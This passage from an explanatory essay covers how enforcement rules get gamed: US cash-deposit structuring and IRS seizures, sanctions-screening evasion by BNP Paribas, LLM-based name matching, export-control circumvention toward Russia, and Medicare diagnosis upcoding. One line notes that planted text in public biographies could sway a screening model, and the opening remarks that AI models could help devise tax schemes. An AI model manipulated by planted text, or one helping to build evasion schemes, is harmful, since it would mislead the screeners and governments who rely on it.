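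These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so today's best systems would probably do much better. Better models would also help promoters, who need only one scheme that works, while a government has to deal with all of them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 schemes with IRS researchers but published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who want to design new schemes. But a government can search a bill for schemes before anyone can use them. Two of the 36 came from well-known flaws in the wording of the 2017 tax reform, the same law that Liberty Global tried to exploit.

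## Cash deposits kept under the US reporting limit

Evelyn Gregory's wish to pay less tax did not count against her in court, but American law is stricter about avoiding cash reports. Someone who keeps a cash deposit small so that the bank will not report it commits a crime, even if the money was honestly earned and the tax on it has been paid. As with the purpose tests for tax schemes, the outward form of the transaction does not settle whether it is legal. But the test here is only what the depositor intended, not whether the deposit harmed anything the reports were meant to protect.

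### The limit and the offence

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to help the government detect money laundering. A bank must send the government a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, in one transaction or several on the same day. Software can apply this rule because the threshold is clear. A bank must also file a suspicious activity report when it suspects a crime, which takes judgment.

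Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and the obvious way around this rule is to keep each deposit below the limit. Doing so to avoid the report is a crime called structuring. It can lead to a fine or prison, and the government can take the money. Prosecutors must prove that the person split up transactions, knew about the reporting rule, and meant to avoid the report. They do not have to prove that the money came from a crime.

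The courts disagreed for a time about whether the person must also know that structuring is illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf had paid a gambling debt with cashier's cheques, each bought with cash from a different bank for less than $10,000. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew this was illegal, because the statute punished only people who broke it "willfully". The majority noted that someone might split up deposits for fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars, or to hide wealth from a former spouse.

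Congress responded by removing the word "willfully" from the offence. A restaurant owner who has heard about the reports and makes smaller deposits to avoid them can therefore commit a crime without suspecting it. Unlike theft, this is not something most people would guess is illegal.

### The inspector general's audit

For *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reviewed a random sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. The sample contained 306 of the 431 investigations in which the IRS had used a civil process to seize assets mainly for structuring. Five did not meet the criteria, and in 23 the auditors could not determine where the money came from, which left 278.

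| What TIGTA found | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Money from an illegal source, or other illegal activity | 26 |
| Money from a legal source, with a tax violation | 21 |
| Money from a legal source, with no violation except the alleged structuring | 231 |

In 252 of the 278 cases (91%), the auditors found no evidence of an illegal source for the money or of any illegal activity apart from structuring and, in 21 cases, tax violations. Of these, 210 involved businesses, mostly ones that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants, petrol stations, jewellers and scrap metal dealers. The government kept $17.1 million from the 231 cases in the last row, an average of about $74,000 each.

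Some of those owners may still have been hiding income. The IRS generally did not refer such cases to its own tax auditors, so in most cases nobody checked whether the owner had declared the cash. TIGTA thought the deposit patterns in many cases might indicate tax avoidance, and 39 of the 229 owners whose interview records it read admitted wanting to keep their transactions from the government. But the audit does show that the IRS took money from the 231 owners without establishing that they were dishonest.

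Investigators chose these cases partly because they were quick to resolve. According to TIGTA's summary, the Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", in which investigators seized money and soon negotiated a settlement, because drug trafficking and money laundering cases took longer. Participating state and local agencies could also ask for up to 80% of the proceeds. Of the $57.5 million forfeited from civil seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, $25.3 million went to other agencies. This money gave them little reason to prefer slower cases, though the audit does not establish that it influenced which cases they chose.

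### Taking money without a conviction

In civil forfeiture, the government brings a case against property instead of a person. It doesn't need a conviction, but it has to show that somebody committed a crime and that the property was involved. It only has to show that this is more likely than not, while in a criminal trial it would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

An agent first swore a statement listing the dates and amounts of cash transactions. If a judge found probable cause that the owner had structured them, the judge signed a warrant and agents seized the money. Judges signed warrants in 282 of the 301 investigations that remained in the sample, but they usually heard only the government's side. TIGTA reviewed the warrant applications or similar documents for 235 investigations and found evidence in only six that agents had interviewed the owner first.

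Agents needed the owner's statements to show knowledge and intent, and they usually got them after the seizure, often on the same day. In 110 of the 229 recorded interviews, they did not mention the seizure until the end, and in another 60 they did not mention it at all. They told the owner about rights such as the right to remain silent before questioning in only five interviews. An honest shopkeeper who thought the questions were routine might readily agree that deposits stayed under $10,000, and so supply the evidence agents needed.

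Only one of the 252 owners whose money came from legal sources took the civil case far enough for a judge to decide it. The government had seized $59,675.03 from her account at Fifth Third Bank, and the case went to a federal court in Michigan. The government missed the 90-day deadline to file its complaint, so the court dismissed the case and awarded her legal fees. No judge in any of the 252 forfeitures, including hers, decided after hearing the owner's side whether the owner had structured deposits.

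Owners had good reasons to settle. A lawyer might cost much of what the government had seized, and a settlement could return part of it quickly. In 37 investigations, the government also appeared to have offered not to prosecute if the owner settled, an offer that even an innocent person might accept.

### A pattern shared by launderers and shopkeepers

Enforcers treat large cash deposits as a sign of money laundering. They also treat a run of deposits just under $10,000 as a sign that someone is avoiding a report, and avoiding a report as a sign that the person has something to hide. The IRS seized money mainly because of such runs of deposits, which are three inferences away from the laundering that the law was meant to prevent.

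Suppose, for example, that a region has 1,000 honest businesses that handle cash and 10 that launder money. Nine of the launderers keep their deposits just under the limit, but so do 50 of the honest businesses. The pattern is 18 times as common among launderers, yet about 85% of the businesses that show it are honest. Investigators would need other information about each business to tell which ones launder money.

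TIGTA counted 54 owners who gave reasonable explanations for their deposits, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could handle. In 43 of these cases, it found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation, although IRS procedures required them to consider any realistic defence. The records sometimes contained evidence against evasion, too. In 29% of the 235 sets of documents, the list of transactions that supposedly showed structuring also included some over $10,000, which the bank would have had to report.

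A shopkeeper with an insurance limit, who did not mean to avoid a report, is a false positive even under the letter of the law. Better investigation would solve that problem. But in 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner knew about some kind of form and admitted keeping transactions under $10,000 on purpose. Some told agents they wanted to avoid the time and "hassle" of the paperwork, or that a friend or someone at the bank had advised it. TIGTA regarded these explanations as reasonable too, yet a person who makes smaller deposits to avoid the form seems to have the intent that the offence requires.

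Perfect detection of structuring would therefore not have spared these owners, because they had gamed the rule. Many apparently had nothing to launder, but the law treated avoiding the report as a harm in itself. Owners who did not object to the law's purpose could lose tens of thousands of dollars for avoiding a report that would probably have led to no further action.

### The government's case for the offence

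In *Testimony of John P. Cronan* (2018), the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division defended the law against structuring before a House subcommittee. Cronan argued that structuring deprives investigators of information they use against terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. Without the law, anyone could legally avoid the reports by making smaller deposits, and the people with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to do so.

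This is a good argument for having some penalty, and it also explains why the law does not always require proof of where the money came from. Laundering is meant to make that proof difficult, and a cash business makes it easy to mix criminal takings with honest ones. The IRS told TIGTA that it often seized money before interviewing owners so that they could not move it, as a launderer might well try to do.

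Cronan also stressed that depositing $9,000 is not a crime in itself. The requirement of intent protects innocent people, and a seizure needs the same probable cause as an arrest. But the audit shows that these safeguards did little for owners in practice. Agents inferred intent from the pattern of deposits when they applied for a warrant, and most owners settled before anyone tested that inference in court, whereas an arrested person goes before a judge soon after the arrest.

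The loss of information was also smaller than Cronan's argument suggests. In 37% of the sets of documents that TIGTA reviewed, the bank had filed a currency transaction report anyway, because the customer's cash for the day totaled more than $10,000. Banks can also report suspected structuring. The government can use such a report to start an investigation, and it loses little by waiting for the results before it keeps anyone's money.

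### Reform and refunds

In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing money from legal sources for structuring alone, unless there were "exceptional circumstances". The New York Times published an article that month about owners who had lost money without being charged with a crime. Investigations leading to civil seizures for structuring, already in decline, fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year.

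The Justice Department adopted its own policy in March 2015. To seize money without first filing criminal charges, prosecutors now generally need probable cause to believe that it came from a crime or was meant to further or conceal one. A US Attorney or the head of the department's money laundering section can personally approve an exception. Prosecutors who find that they lack the evidence to win at trial must have the money returned within seven days.

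These policies tied enforcement to harm again, but agencies can ignore or reverse their own policies. ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that in more than a quarter of the later cases TIGTA reviewed, the government had either not followed the new policy or left no evidence that it had. In 2019, Congress made the change harder to undo by passing the Taxpayer First Act, which lets the IRS seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. An owner who asks for a court hearing must normally get one within 30 days or get the money back. Structuring itself remained a crime.

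Getting refunds for old seizures was harder. TIGTA recommended that the IRS return the money in cases where it had found no other wrongdoing, and warned that some owners would be reluctant to deal with the government again. The IRS instead sent about 1,860 letters inviting people to petition for their money. It decided some petitions itself and passed 256 to the Justice Department because those forfeitures had gone through the courts. The department granted 41, returning $1.9 million, and denied 215, keeping $22.2 million.

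Cronan said that the reasons for denial included convictions, drug and tax crimes, and further structuring after the seizure. He did not say how many of the 215 petitioners these reasons applied to. The department also had to presume that each forfeiture was valid. Anyone who had structured deposits could not qualify as an innocent owner and could only ask for leniency, so showing that the money was legally earned did not by itself entitle them to a refund.

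### Changing the limit in 2025 and 2026

Anthony (2026), a researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, told Congress that a transaction below $10,000 is one of the two most common reasons for a suspicious activity report. In October 2025, banking regulators and FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, issued guidance on when banks must file them. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a bank need not file a report merely because transactions are at or near the limit. It has to file only if it has some reason to suspect unlawful activity.

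Structuring is still illegal under the guidance, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* advises banks to keep monitoring for it. Each bank still decides when a pattern gives "reason to suspect". A bank that fears a penalty for missing a launderer may keep reporting shopkeepers, since an unnecessary report costs it much less than a penalty would.

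Inflation has brought more ordinary businesses near the limit. Anthony traces the $10,000 figure to a 1945 executive order, when it was worth about $180,000 in today's money. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise the limit to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A House committee approved the bill 30 to 24, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026), and The Washington Times (2025) describes a Senate bill with the same limit. Neither had become law by mid-September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher limits of its own.

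A $30,000 limit would be well above what many small shops deposit, so fewer honest owners would have any reason to think about it. It would also let launderers deposit three times as much at once without a report. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury may also consider how long a bank has known a customer. That would help an established restaurant more than a new one, but a launderer could buy an established one.

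Near the Mexican border, the government has instead lowered the limit. FinCEN ordered some businesses there to report cash transactions as small as $200, and Anthony cites one small business that expected to go from nine reports a week to 50,000. A Texas court blocked the order, saying it "overreaches", and FinCEN reissued it with a higher limit. By September 2026, certain cheque-cashing and money-transfer firms and similar businesses in Texas and New Mexico had to report cash transactions from $1,000, according to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026). A lower limit makes splitting a large sum more work, but it also puts people who send part of their wages to relatives into a database meant for finding criminals.

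## Sanctions filters on payments and on exported goods

To enforce sanctions, a bank has to know who is sending or receiving money, whereas to report large cash deposits it only has to count the money. Governments publish lists of people, companies and other organisations that banks may not serve. The main American list comes from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and the UK, the EU and the United Nations keep their own lists. The United States also bans most business with a few whole countries.

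Export controls similarly list products that firms may not sell to a certain country. Software can easily check a payment message or customs form against a list, but the check is of little use when the message or form does not show where the money or goods are really going.

### How banks compare names

When one bank sends money to another, the payment message normally includes the names and addresses of the payer and the recipient. Screening software compares these details with the entries on sanctions lists, gives each pair a similarity score, and holds the payment if a score passes a threshold. An employee then decides whether the customer is the listed party.

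Exact comparison would miss many listed parties, because people abbreviate, misspell and transliterate names in different ways. Banks therefore use "fuzzy" matching. One common method, edit distance, counts the single characters that must be changed, added or deleted to turn one text into another. This is an unreliable way to tell whether two texts refer to the same thing. "12 Mill Street" is one edit away from "22 Mill Street", a different address, but four edits away from "12 Mill St.", the same address. A threshold loose enough to match the abbreviated address will also match the different one. A program can write out common abbreviations before comparing, but "St." may also stand for "Saint".

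### Payments with the names left out

A sender can defeat a filter that searches payments for sanctioned names by leaving the name out. BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, admitted to doing this in the *Statement of Facts* it agreed with the US Department of Justice for a criminal case in New York. Between 2004 and 2012, the bank conspired to move at least $8.8 billion through the US financial system for sanctioned parties in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

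Banks in the United States handling these dollar payments screened the messages for embargoed countries, listed parties and other revealing words. BNP Paribas agreed with its Sudanese clients to leave their names out of the messages. Until 2004, its written policy barred staff from naming Sudanese entities in messages to American banks. The bank also passed payments through other foreign banks, so that the American bank saw only the intermediary as the sender. When a filter stopped a payment connected with Cuba, staff sometimes removed the reference and sent the payment again through a different American bank.

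Disguise was much better evidence of bad intent here than on TikTok, where a user who writes "unalive" may not be breaking any rule. Some of the payment orders carried a stamp warning of the US embargo. The bank's employees did have one excuse, because a law firm suggested in October 2004 that American penalties might not reach BNP Paribas if it used an American bank outside its own group. Further legal opinions in 2006 undermined that advice, and in July 2006 the bank accepted in its own policy that American sanctions applied to dollar payments by foreign banks. The bank then moved about $6.4 billion more for Sudanese clients. Compliance officers had objected, but managers overruled them. At one meeting in 2005, a senior executive dismissed their concerns and asked that nobody take minutes.

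BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 and agreed to forfeit $8.83 billion, the amount it had moved, and to pay a $140 million fine.

BNP Paribas stopped its dollar business with Sudan in June 2007, after OFAC officials raised concerns in person and asked for an internal investigation. Other banks' research brought an Iranian case to light. The client was a company registered in Dubai and wholly owned by an Iranian energy group. In December 2011 a British bank blocked one of its payments because of the company's ties to Iran, and a month later the American branch of a German bank rejected another after finding that people in Iran controlled the company. BNP Paribas had the ownership on file from its own customer checks, yet it kept processing the company's payments until November 2012.

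The sending bank therefore had the information that the American filters needed, and better filters could not have found it in the messages. American authorities could get it only by investigating, or by making the penalty for withholding it large enough to deter the sender.

### Language models as name matchers

Better reading can still help tell similar names apart. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, tested whether language models compare names better than fuzzy methods do. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four texts: an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a variant with the same meaning and a lookalike with a different meaning. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" is a variant of "Havin Bank Limited", while "Haven Banking Co." is a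 lookalike. GPT-4o helped write the variants and lookalikes, and the researchers reviewed them.

Eight other models, one larger and one smaller from each of Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, then scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100. The strongest fuzzy program in the comparison standardised common abbreviations, then chose among several matching methods. The first two rows below compare the language models with that program, averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95.

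| | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Change in false positives | −92% | −80% |
| Change in true matches found | +11% | +11% |
| Average time per pair | 0.45 seconds | 0.34 seconds |

The 11% is a relative gain. If the fuzzy program found 80 of every 100 true matches, the language models would find about 89.

With fuzzy methods, a stricter threshold reduced false positives but missed many more true matches. The language models largely avoided this tradeoff because they scored most pairs near 0 or 100, so moving the threshold made little difference. Changing a threshold trades one kind of error for the other, but a more accurate measurement can reduce both.

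The language models were more accurate but much slower. Fuzzy methods compared 400 pairs in about seven milliseconds, while the larger language models took three minutes, about 25,000 times as long. At those speeds, checking one name against a sanctions list of 10,000 entries would take a fuzzy program less than a fifth of a second and a larger language model 75 minutes.

Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade. The program first accepts identical texts as matches. It then rejects pairs with a fuzzy score below 45, accepts those above 98, and sends only the rest to a language model. This cut the larger models' average time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, and using only the fastest of them halved the time again. The researchers chose 45 and 98 by comparing fuzzy scores with the right answers, so a bank with different data would have to set its own limits and might lose some accuracy.

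The slower check could still save time overall, because people review the payments that a filter holds. Suppose a bank wrongly holds 5,000 payments a day and each review takes ten minutes. Those reviews would take more than 800 hours. If the 92% reduction also occurred at this bank, 400 payments would remain and the reviews would take about 67 hours.

The result might not carry over to real sanctions screening, for several reasons. The researchers compared one pair of names at a time and did not search whole lists. Half of their pairs were true matches, whereas almost no ordinary payment involves a listed party. They left out the names of individual people, which often have several phonetic spellings. All ten countries in the test use the Latin alphabet, but the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Persian. Newer models may handle names from these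 languages well, but the study provides no evidence on this.

The test also included no senders who were trying to hide. A language model that can recognise a misspelled name still cannot recover a name that a bank has removed, as BNP Paribas did.

### Two models and a human reviewer

Some organisations that prepare screening data now combine language models with human review. OpenSanctions publishes a database of sanctioned parties and politicians drawn from many official lists, and it has to work out which records describe the same person. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* describes giving each likely pair to two models. One decides whether the records match, and the other looks for reasons to distrust that decision. If the models disagree, a person decides.

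In one case, a conventional program gave two Austrian records a similarity of 0.97 out of 1. Both described a substitute member of a village council, but one village was Schlins and the other Schruns. The language model correctly kept the records apart. In another case, one model recommended merging two records of a Chinese politician, and the second advised against it because the records named different provinces. The models also make odd mistakes. Some have treated it as doubtful that a defence minister could later become prime minister, because the jobs are so different.

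This work is slower and more careful than screening live payments, and a person sees only the pairs on which the models disagree. If both models make the same mistake, nobody catches it at that stage. OpenSanctions links its records to their sources so people can check decisions later.

Giving an enforcer richer information also brings new risks, including more places for people to game it. A bank's private notes might help a model distinguish two customers, but they may also contain gossip and prejudice. OpenSanctions cites notes leaked from the British private bank Coutts in 2023 that described the politician Nigel Farage as a "disingenuous grifter" alongside financial facts about him. Public biographies may be no safer, since public relations firms already edit them and someone could plant text to influence a model.

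### Customers whom banks refuse

A false match can block a purchase as well as delay a payment. In 2011 a Californian car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because a credit report described his name as a possible match with OFAC's list. TransUnion, which produced the report, had compared only first and last names. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered the claims of 8,185 people whose files TransUnion had marked with such alerts. It held that only the 1,853 whose misleading reports had gone to other businesses could sue over the alerts. Comparing dates of birth as well as names would rule out most such coincidences.

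Ramirez was a false positive, and better matching can help people like him. It helps less when banks refuse customers because of their type of business or the countries they deal with, a practice bankers call de-risking. In a 2023 strategy, the US Treasury found that this particularly affects small money-transfer firms that immigrants use, charities working in dangerous places and foreign banks with little dollar business. The Treasury identified profitability as the main factor in de-risking.

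The less a bank earns from a customer, the less sanctions risk it will accept. Suppose a customer brings in $200 a year, and serving a sanctioned party by mistake would cost the bank $10 million. A bank that considers only its own money will refuse any customer whose chance of being sanctioned is above 1 in 50,000. If it refuses customers at that threshold, it turns away 49,999 innocent customers for each sanctioned one. The bank gives up $200 a year for each innocent customer, but a charity that cannot pay its staff abroad may lose far more.

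A language model would not remove this incentive. Even if it correctly reported that a charity was not on any sanctions list, the bank could still decide that the account was not worth the risk. Regulators would have to change the bank's incentives, for example by protecting banks that check carefully or by letting refused customers challenge the decision.

### Restricted goods that still reach Russia

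After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan, the UK and their partners banned the sale of many goods to Russia. Their common list of the most important military goods covers 50 product types, including microchips, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. Exporters declare a product code and a destination, which customs software can check against the rules. But the declared destination is only a proxy for the final user, because a buyer in a third country can import the goods lawfully and send them on to Russia.

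Two editions of a tracker from the Kyiv School of Economics measure the results. The first, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), found that the value of Russia's imports of the listed goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period, even though its arms industry needed more of them. Direct sales from the countries that imposed the controls almost stopped. China's share of the reported supply rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75%.

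These figures miss some of the trade. Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data, so the researchers rely on other countries' reports of their sales to it. Governments that fear sanctions have a reason to hide such sales, and some publish nothing. One of these is the United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of the goods in 2023. KSE Institute (2026), the school's research centre, adds that public data cannot separate goods made in China from Western goods shipped through China.

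The second edition, by Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), found little evidence that the sanctioning countries had rerouted their former exports on a large scale through Russia's customs union with its neighbours. There were suspicious exceptions, such as Swedish, American and Latvian network equipment, and suspected schemes of this kind usually sent the goods to Kazakhstan. Hong Kong took over much of the trade in two important types of microchip, possibly by forwarding Western products. Ukrainian authorities still regularly find Western components in Russian weapons. The controls probably reduced Russia's supply substantially, but a weapon may need only a few of the components that get through.

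Russia also pays more for what it buys. By 2025 it paid Chinese sellers roughly four times what their other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. Across all suppliers, its premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock caution that such estimates depend heavily on method, and Russia was already paying Chinese sellers more in 2021. But according to a separate Bank of Finland study reported by The Moscow Times (2025), the prices of controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere.

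Higher prices can raise the dollar value of imports even when their volume falls. According to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings rose by 76% in dollars over the same period while their volume fell by 13%, so the average price doubled. In terms of Hardt and colleagues' model, the controls have raised the cost of gaming, but the extra money goes to the sellers, which gives more of them a reason to take part.

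### The warning to Indian banks

The American government cannot inspect a warehouse in India, but it can threaten the banks that handle the payments. A bank that loses access to the dollar system cannot easily find a substitute. An executive order of December 2023 authorised sanctions on foreign banks that help to pay for Russia's military supplies. These are secondary sanctions, which penalise outsiders for dealing with the original target.

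Risinger and colleagues describe what happened to Indian exports of one group of listed goods, which includes electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras.

| Period | Indian exports of these goods to Russia |
|---|---|
| Average month in 2023 | $1–10 million |
| June 2024 | $69 million |
| August 2024 | $137 million |
| September 2024 | $7 million |

In July 2024, Wally Adeyemo, then the deputy US Treasury secretary, reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association with a thinly veiled threat against banks that financed such sales. Exports peaked the next month and then fell by 95%. The delay may mean that banks needed time to react, or that another cause contributed. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the threat, but also mention efforts by Russia and India to balance their trade. They note that similar warnings changed behaviour in Central Asia.

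Banks enforce sanctions effectively because they earn little from a sale and could lose a great deal. Exporters have the opposite incentive because they lose sales by scrutinizing buyers, just as the Australian platforms lost users by enforcing the age limit. Governments should therefore expect banks to be too cautious and exporters not cautious enough. The figures for September 2024 do not show how many of the missing cameras and components were for civilian use. India had not joined the controls, so its exporters may have lost sales that were legal in India.

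The threat has also done less to reduce China's role. The premium Russia paid Chinese sellers did not rise immediately after the executive order, and China remained by far the largest supplier.

### Duties on exporters and listed people

The EU has tried to make exporters look beyond the declared destination. For certain sensitive goods, their contracts must include a "no Russia" clause, which forbids the buyer to re-export the goods to Russia. In April 2026 the EU also required this clause and checks on the buyer for tanker sales, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). The UK government's guidance for British businesses, *Countering Russian sanctions evasion and circumvention* (2025, updated March 2026), identifies goods at higher risk of diversion.

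EU law also forbids knowingly and intentionally taking part in activities whose "object or effect" is to circumvent the sanctions. As with purpose tests in tax law, someone can break this rule while obeying the wording of every specific ban. In *Afrasiabi* (2011), a case about Iran, the EU's Court of Justice held that such a ban covers people who do not aim to circumvent sanctions but know they may be doing so and accept that. The EU added the same standard to its Russia sanctions in 2024.

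Suppose a German firm receives a large order for bearings from a Kyrgyz trading company founded last month. The firm does not want to supply Russia, but it realises that the bearings may end up there. If it ships them anyway, it may be breaking the law, even though bearings can legally be exported to Kyrgyzstan. A firm with no reason for suspicion is safe. This protects honest exporters better than a ban on every sale whose goods end up in Russia, but they must judge how much suspicion is too much. The easiest response is to refuse all new customers in the region, including those who need the bearings for their own machines.

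People on sanctions lists also adjust to the rules. Challet's *Chasing loopholes* (2026), a legal study of the EU's measures, describes Russian businesspeople who resigned or sold their shares and then argued that they no longer met the criteria for sanctions. Some of these departures may have been real, and others may have been staged. Since May 2025, the EU has presumed that such people are still leading businesspeople unless sufficient, recent and reliable information shows otherwise.

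Challet considers this legally questionable because it effectively reverses the burden of proof. It also weakens the incentive to leave, since people who truly give up a business may stay on the list because they can't prove it. EU courts have accepted some of the other new measures, including a duty on listed people to declare their assets. The courts still require the EU to give reasons and evidence for each asset freeze and to follow the wording of its own criteria.

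Enforcement is slower than the trade it is meant to stop. More than 160 national authorities share the work of enforcing EU sanctions, and all 27 member states must agree to new ones. Challet notes that long negotiations over a ban on Russian diamonds gave Russia time to redirect its exports.

### Restrictions on a whole country

In June 2023 the EU gave itself the power to ban exports of particular goods to a country that persistently fails to stop their diversion to Russia. Ropes & Gray's *The EU's 20th Sanctions Package Against Russia* explains that the EU first used this power in April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan. European firms may no longer sell computer-controlled machine tools or certain telecommunications equipment there. Fergana's *EU Hits Kyrgyzstan With First-Ever Anti-Circumvention Sanctions in 20th Russia Package* lists routers and modems among the banned telecommunications equipment.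 The law firm Kinstellar notes that the decision relied on trade data and that the EU could apply the same method to other countries.

Trade data can show that a country is buying more than it plausibly needs, but not which buyers are responsible. Suppose a country's imports of machine tools rise from 100 a year to 500 after sanctions begin. Most of the extra 400 probably go to Russia. A complete ban on exporting machine tools to that country would stop them, but it would also stop the 100 that local workshops need. The ban is easier to enforce than the "object or effect" test because it again depends only on the product and the declared destination. For the same reason, diverters can evade it by routing goods through another country.

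The EU kept adding to its sanctions on Russia during 2026. A July package targeted organisations in several non-EU countries for circumvention (Steptoe, *EU Council Adopts 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia*). In October the EU sanctioned three people and nine entities for importing sanctioned goods into Russia and for circumventing energy and financial sanctions (Council of the EU, *Closing loopholes*, 2026). On 23 November the Commission proposed a 22nd package, which would also target third countries that help Russia evade sanctions (Xinhua, *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia*, 2026). One proposal would ban European firms from dealing with cryptocurrency companies registered in Kyrgyzstan. The United States may also strengthen its sanctions considerably. The Senate has passed a bill to do so, according to the *Sanctions Monitoring Report* (2026), a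 Ukrainian review of July's events.

*Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (KSE Institute, August 2026) concluded that measures against circumvention had advanced but that the structure of the sanctions remained "largely unchanged". It attributed this mainly to the war in Iran, which had disrupted energy supplies and made governments reluctant to restrict Russian exports further.

The EU removes some parties from its lists, which gives listed firms a reason to comply. In April it removed 11 ships, as well as five foreign financial firms that had promised to stop the conduct it had listed them for. In November it lifted export restrictions on another organisation that had changed its behaviour and given "credible assurances", according to The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). A Kyrgyz workshop that never sold anything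 to Russia has no similar way to escape the ban on machine tools, because the ban applies to its whole country.

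## Diagnosis codes and payments to US health insurers

The US government pays private health insurers more for sicker members. Because it cannot easily tell which insurers exaggerate how sick their members are, it cuts payments to all of them. This is a blanket measure, like the EU's ban on machine tools for Kyrgyzstan.

Medicare is the public health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. About 55% of eligible people instead choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member and the insurer pays for the care. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, projects in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that these payments will total $615 billion in 2026.

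### How a diagnosis changes a payment

If the government paid insurers the same amount for every member, insurers would profit by avoiding sick people. The government therefore multiplies a base rate by each member's risk score, which depends on age, sex, a few other personal facts and the diagnoses recorded in the previous year. Insurers submit the diagnoses as codes to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.

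In a MedPAC example using 2022 rates, an insurer received $6,726 a year for an 80-year-old man based on his age and sex, plus $1,284 if it recorded diabetes without complications, for a total of $8,010. Recording vascular disease as well added $3,620. This raised the payment by 45%, to $11,630, whether or not the man received any more treatment.

A diagnosis code is a proxy for illness, and the insurer that reports the code also gains from it. CMS requires each diagnosis to come from a hospital or a visit with a health professional and to have support in the medical record, but the payment formula uses only the code.

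### Thoroughness, exaggeration and fraud

An insurer may honestly report many codes because it keeps more complete records than doctors in traditional Medicare do. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for procedures, so they gain little by listing every condition a patient has, and they often leave some out.

The government will still overpay that insurer, because CMS calculates the value of each code from traditional Medicare's incomplete records. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients have a disease that costs $2,000 a year to treat, but doctors in traditional Medicare record it for only 20. The 20 unrecorded cases raise the average cost of the 80 patients without the code by $500. The formula therefore includes $500 in everyone's basic payment and adds $1,500 for the code. For traditional Medicare's patients, this adds up to the true cost of $80,000. An insurer that has identical patients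 and correctly records all 40 cases receives $110,000.

Exaggeration is harder to identify because the severity of a disease is partly a matter of judgment. MedPAC found that private plans recorded diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare did, but diabetes with complications far more often. Fraud means submitting diagnoses that the insurer knows to be false. Government auditors checked cases in which a doctor's visit produced a code for an acute stroke but there was no hospital record of one, and found that the code was wrong 96% of the time. Usually the patient had had a stroke in the past, and the code for that would have added nothing to the payment. Such an audit can't establish whether anyone knew the code was wrong.

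The formula pays the same for an accurate code, an exaggerated one and a false one. Comparing codes with patients' actual health does not fully distinguish them. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues (2025) that used medical records and laboratory tests and found obesity was no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare. Yet Kronick and colleagues (2025) found that private plans reported it 96% more often. The difference could come from doctors in traditional Medicare leaving out true cases, private plans adding false ones, or both.

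Insurers also search for diagnoses themselves. In chart reviews, they look through medical records, sometimes with AI, for conditions missing from doctors' claims. In health risk assessments, they ask members about their health, often at home. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses found only in these two ways brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023. Several lawsuits allege that insurers used chart reviews to add missing codes but not to remove wrong ones.

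An insurer that refuses to take part loses customers as well as money, because higher scores pay for extra benefits such as dental care. In another MedPAC example, three insurers cover identical people at identical cost. The first codes modestly and has $15 a month per member to spend on extras. The second codes more and has $52. The third codes modestly but has the highest quality rating, which gives it $49. Scott Sarran, a MedPAC commissioner, said this creates "irresistible incentives to play the game", according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts Curb Costs*.

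### Estimates and the insurers' reply

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that members of private plans had diagnosis-based risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. They used data on whole counties because healthier or sicker people may prefer one type of coverage, which would also make the average scores of the two groups differ. When people in a county switch to private plans, the county's population does not become sicker, so a rise in its average risk score points to coding.

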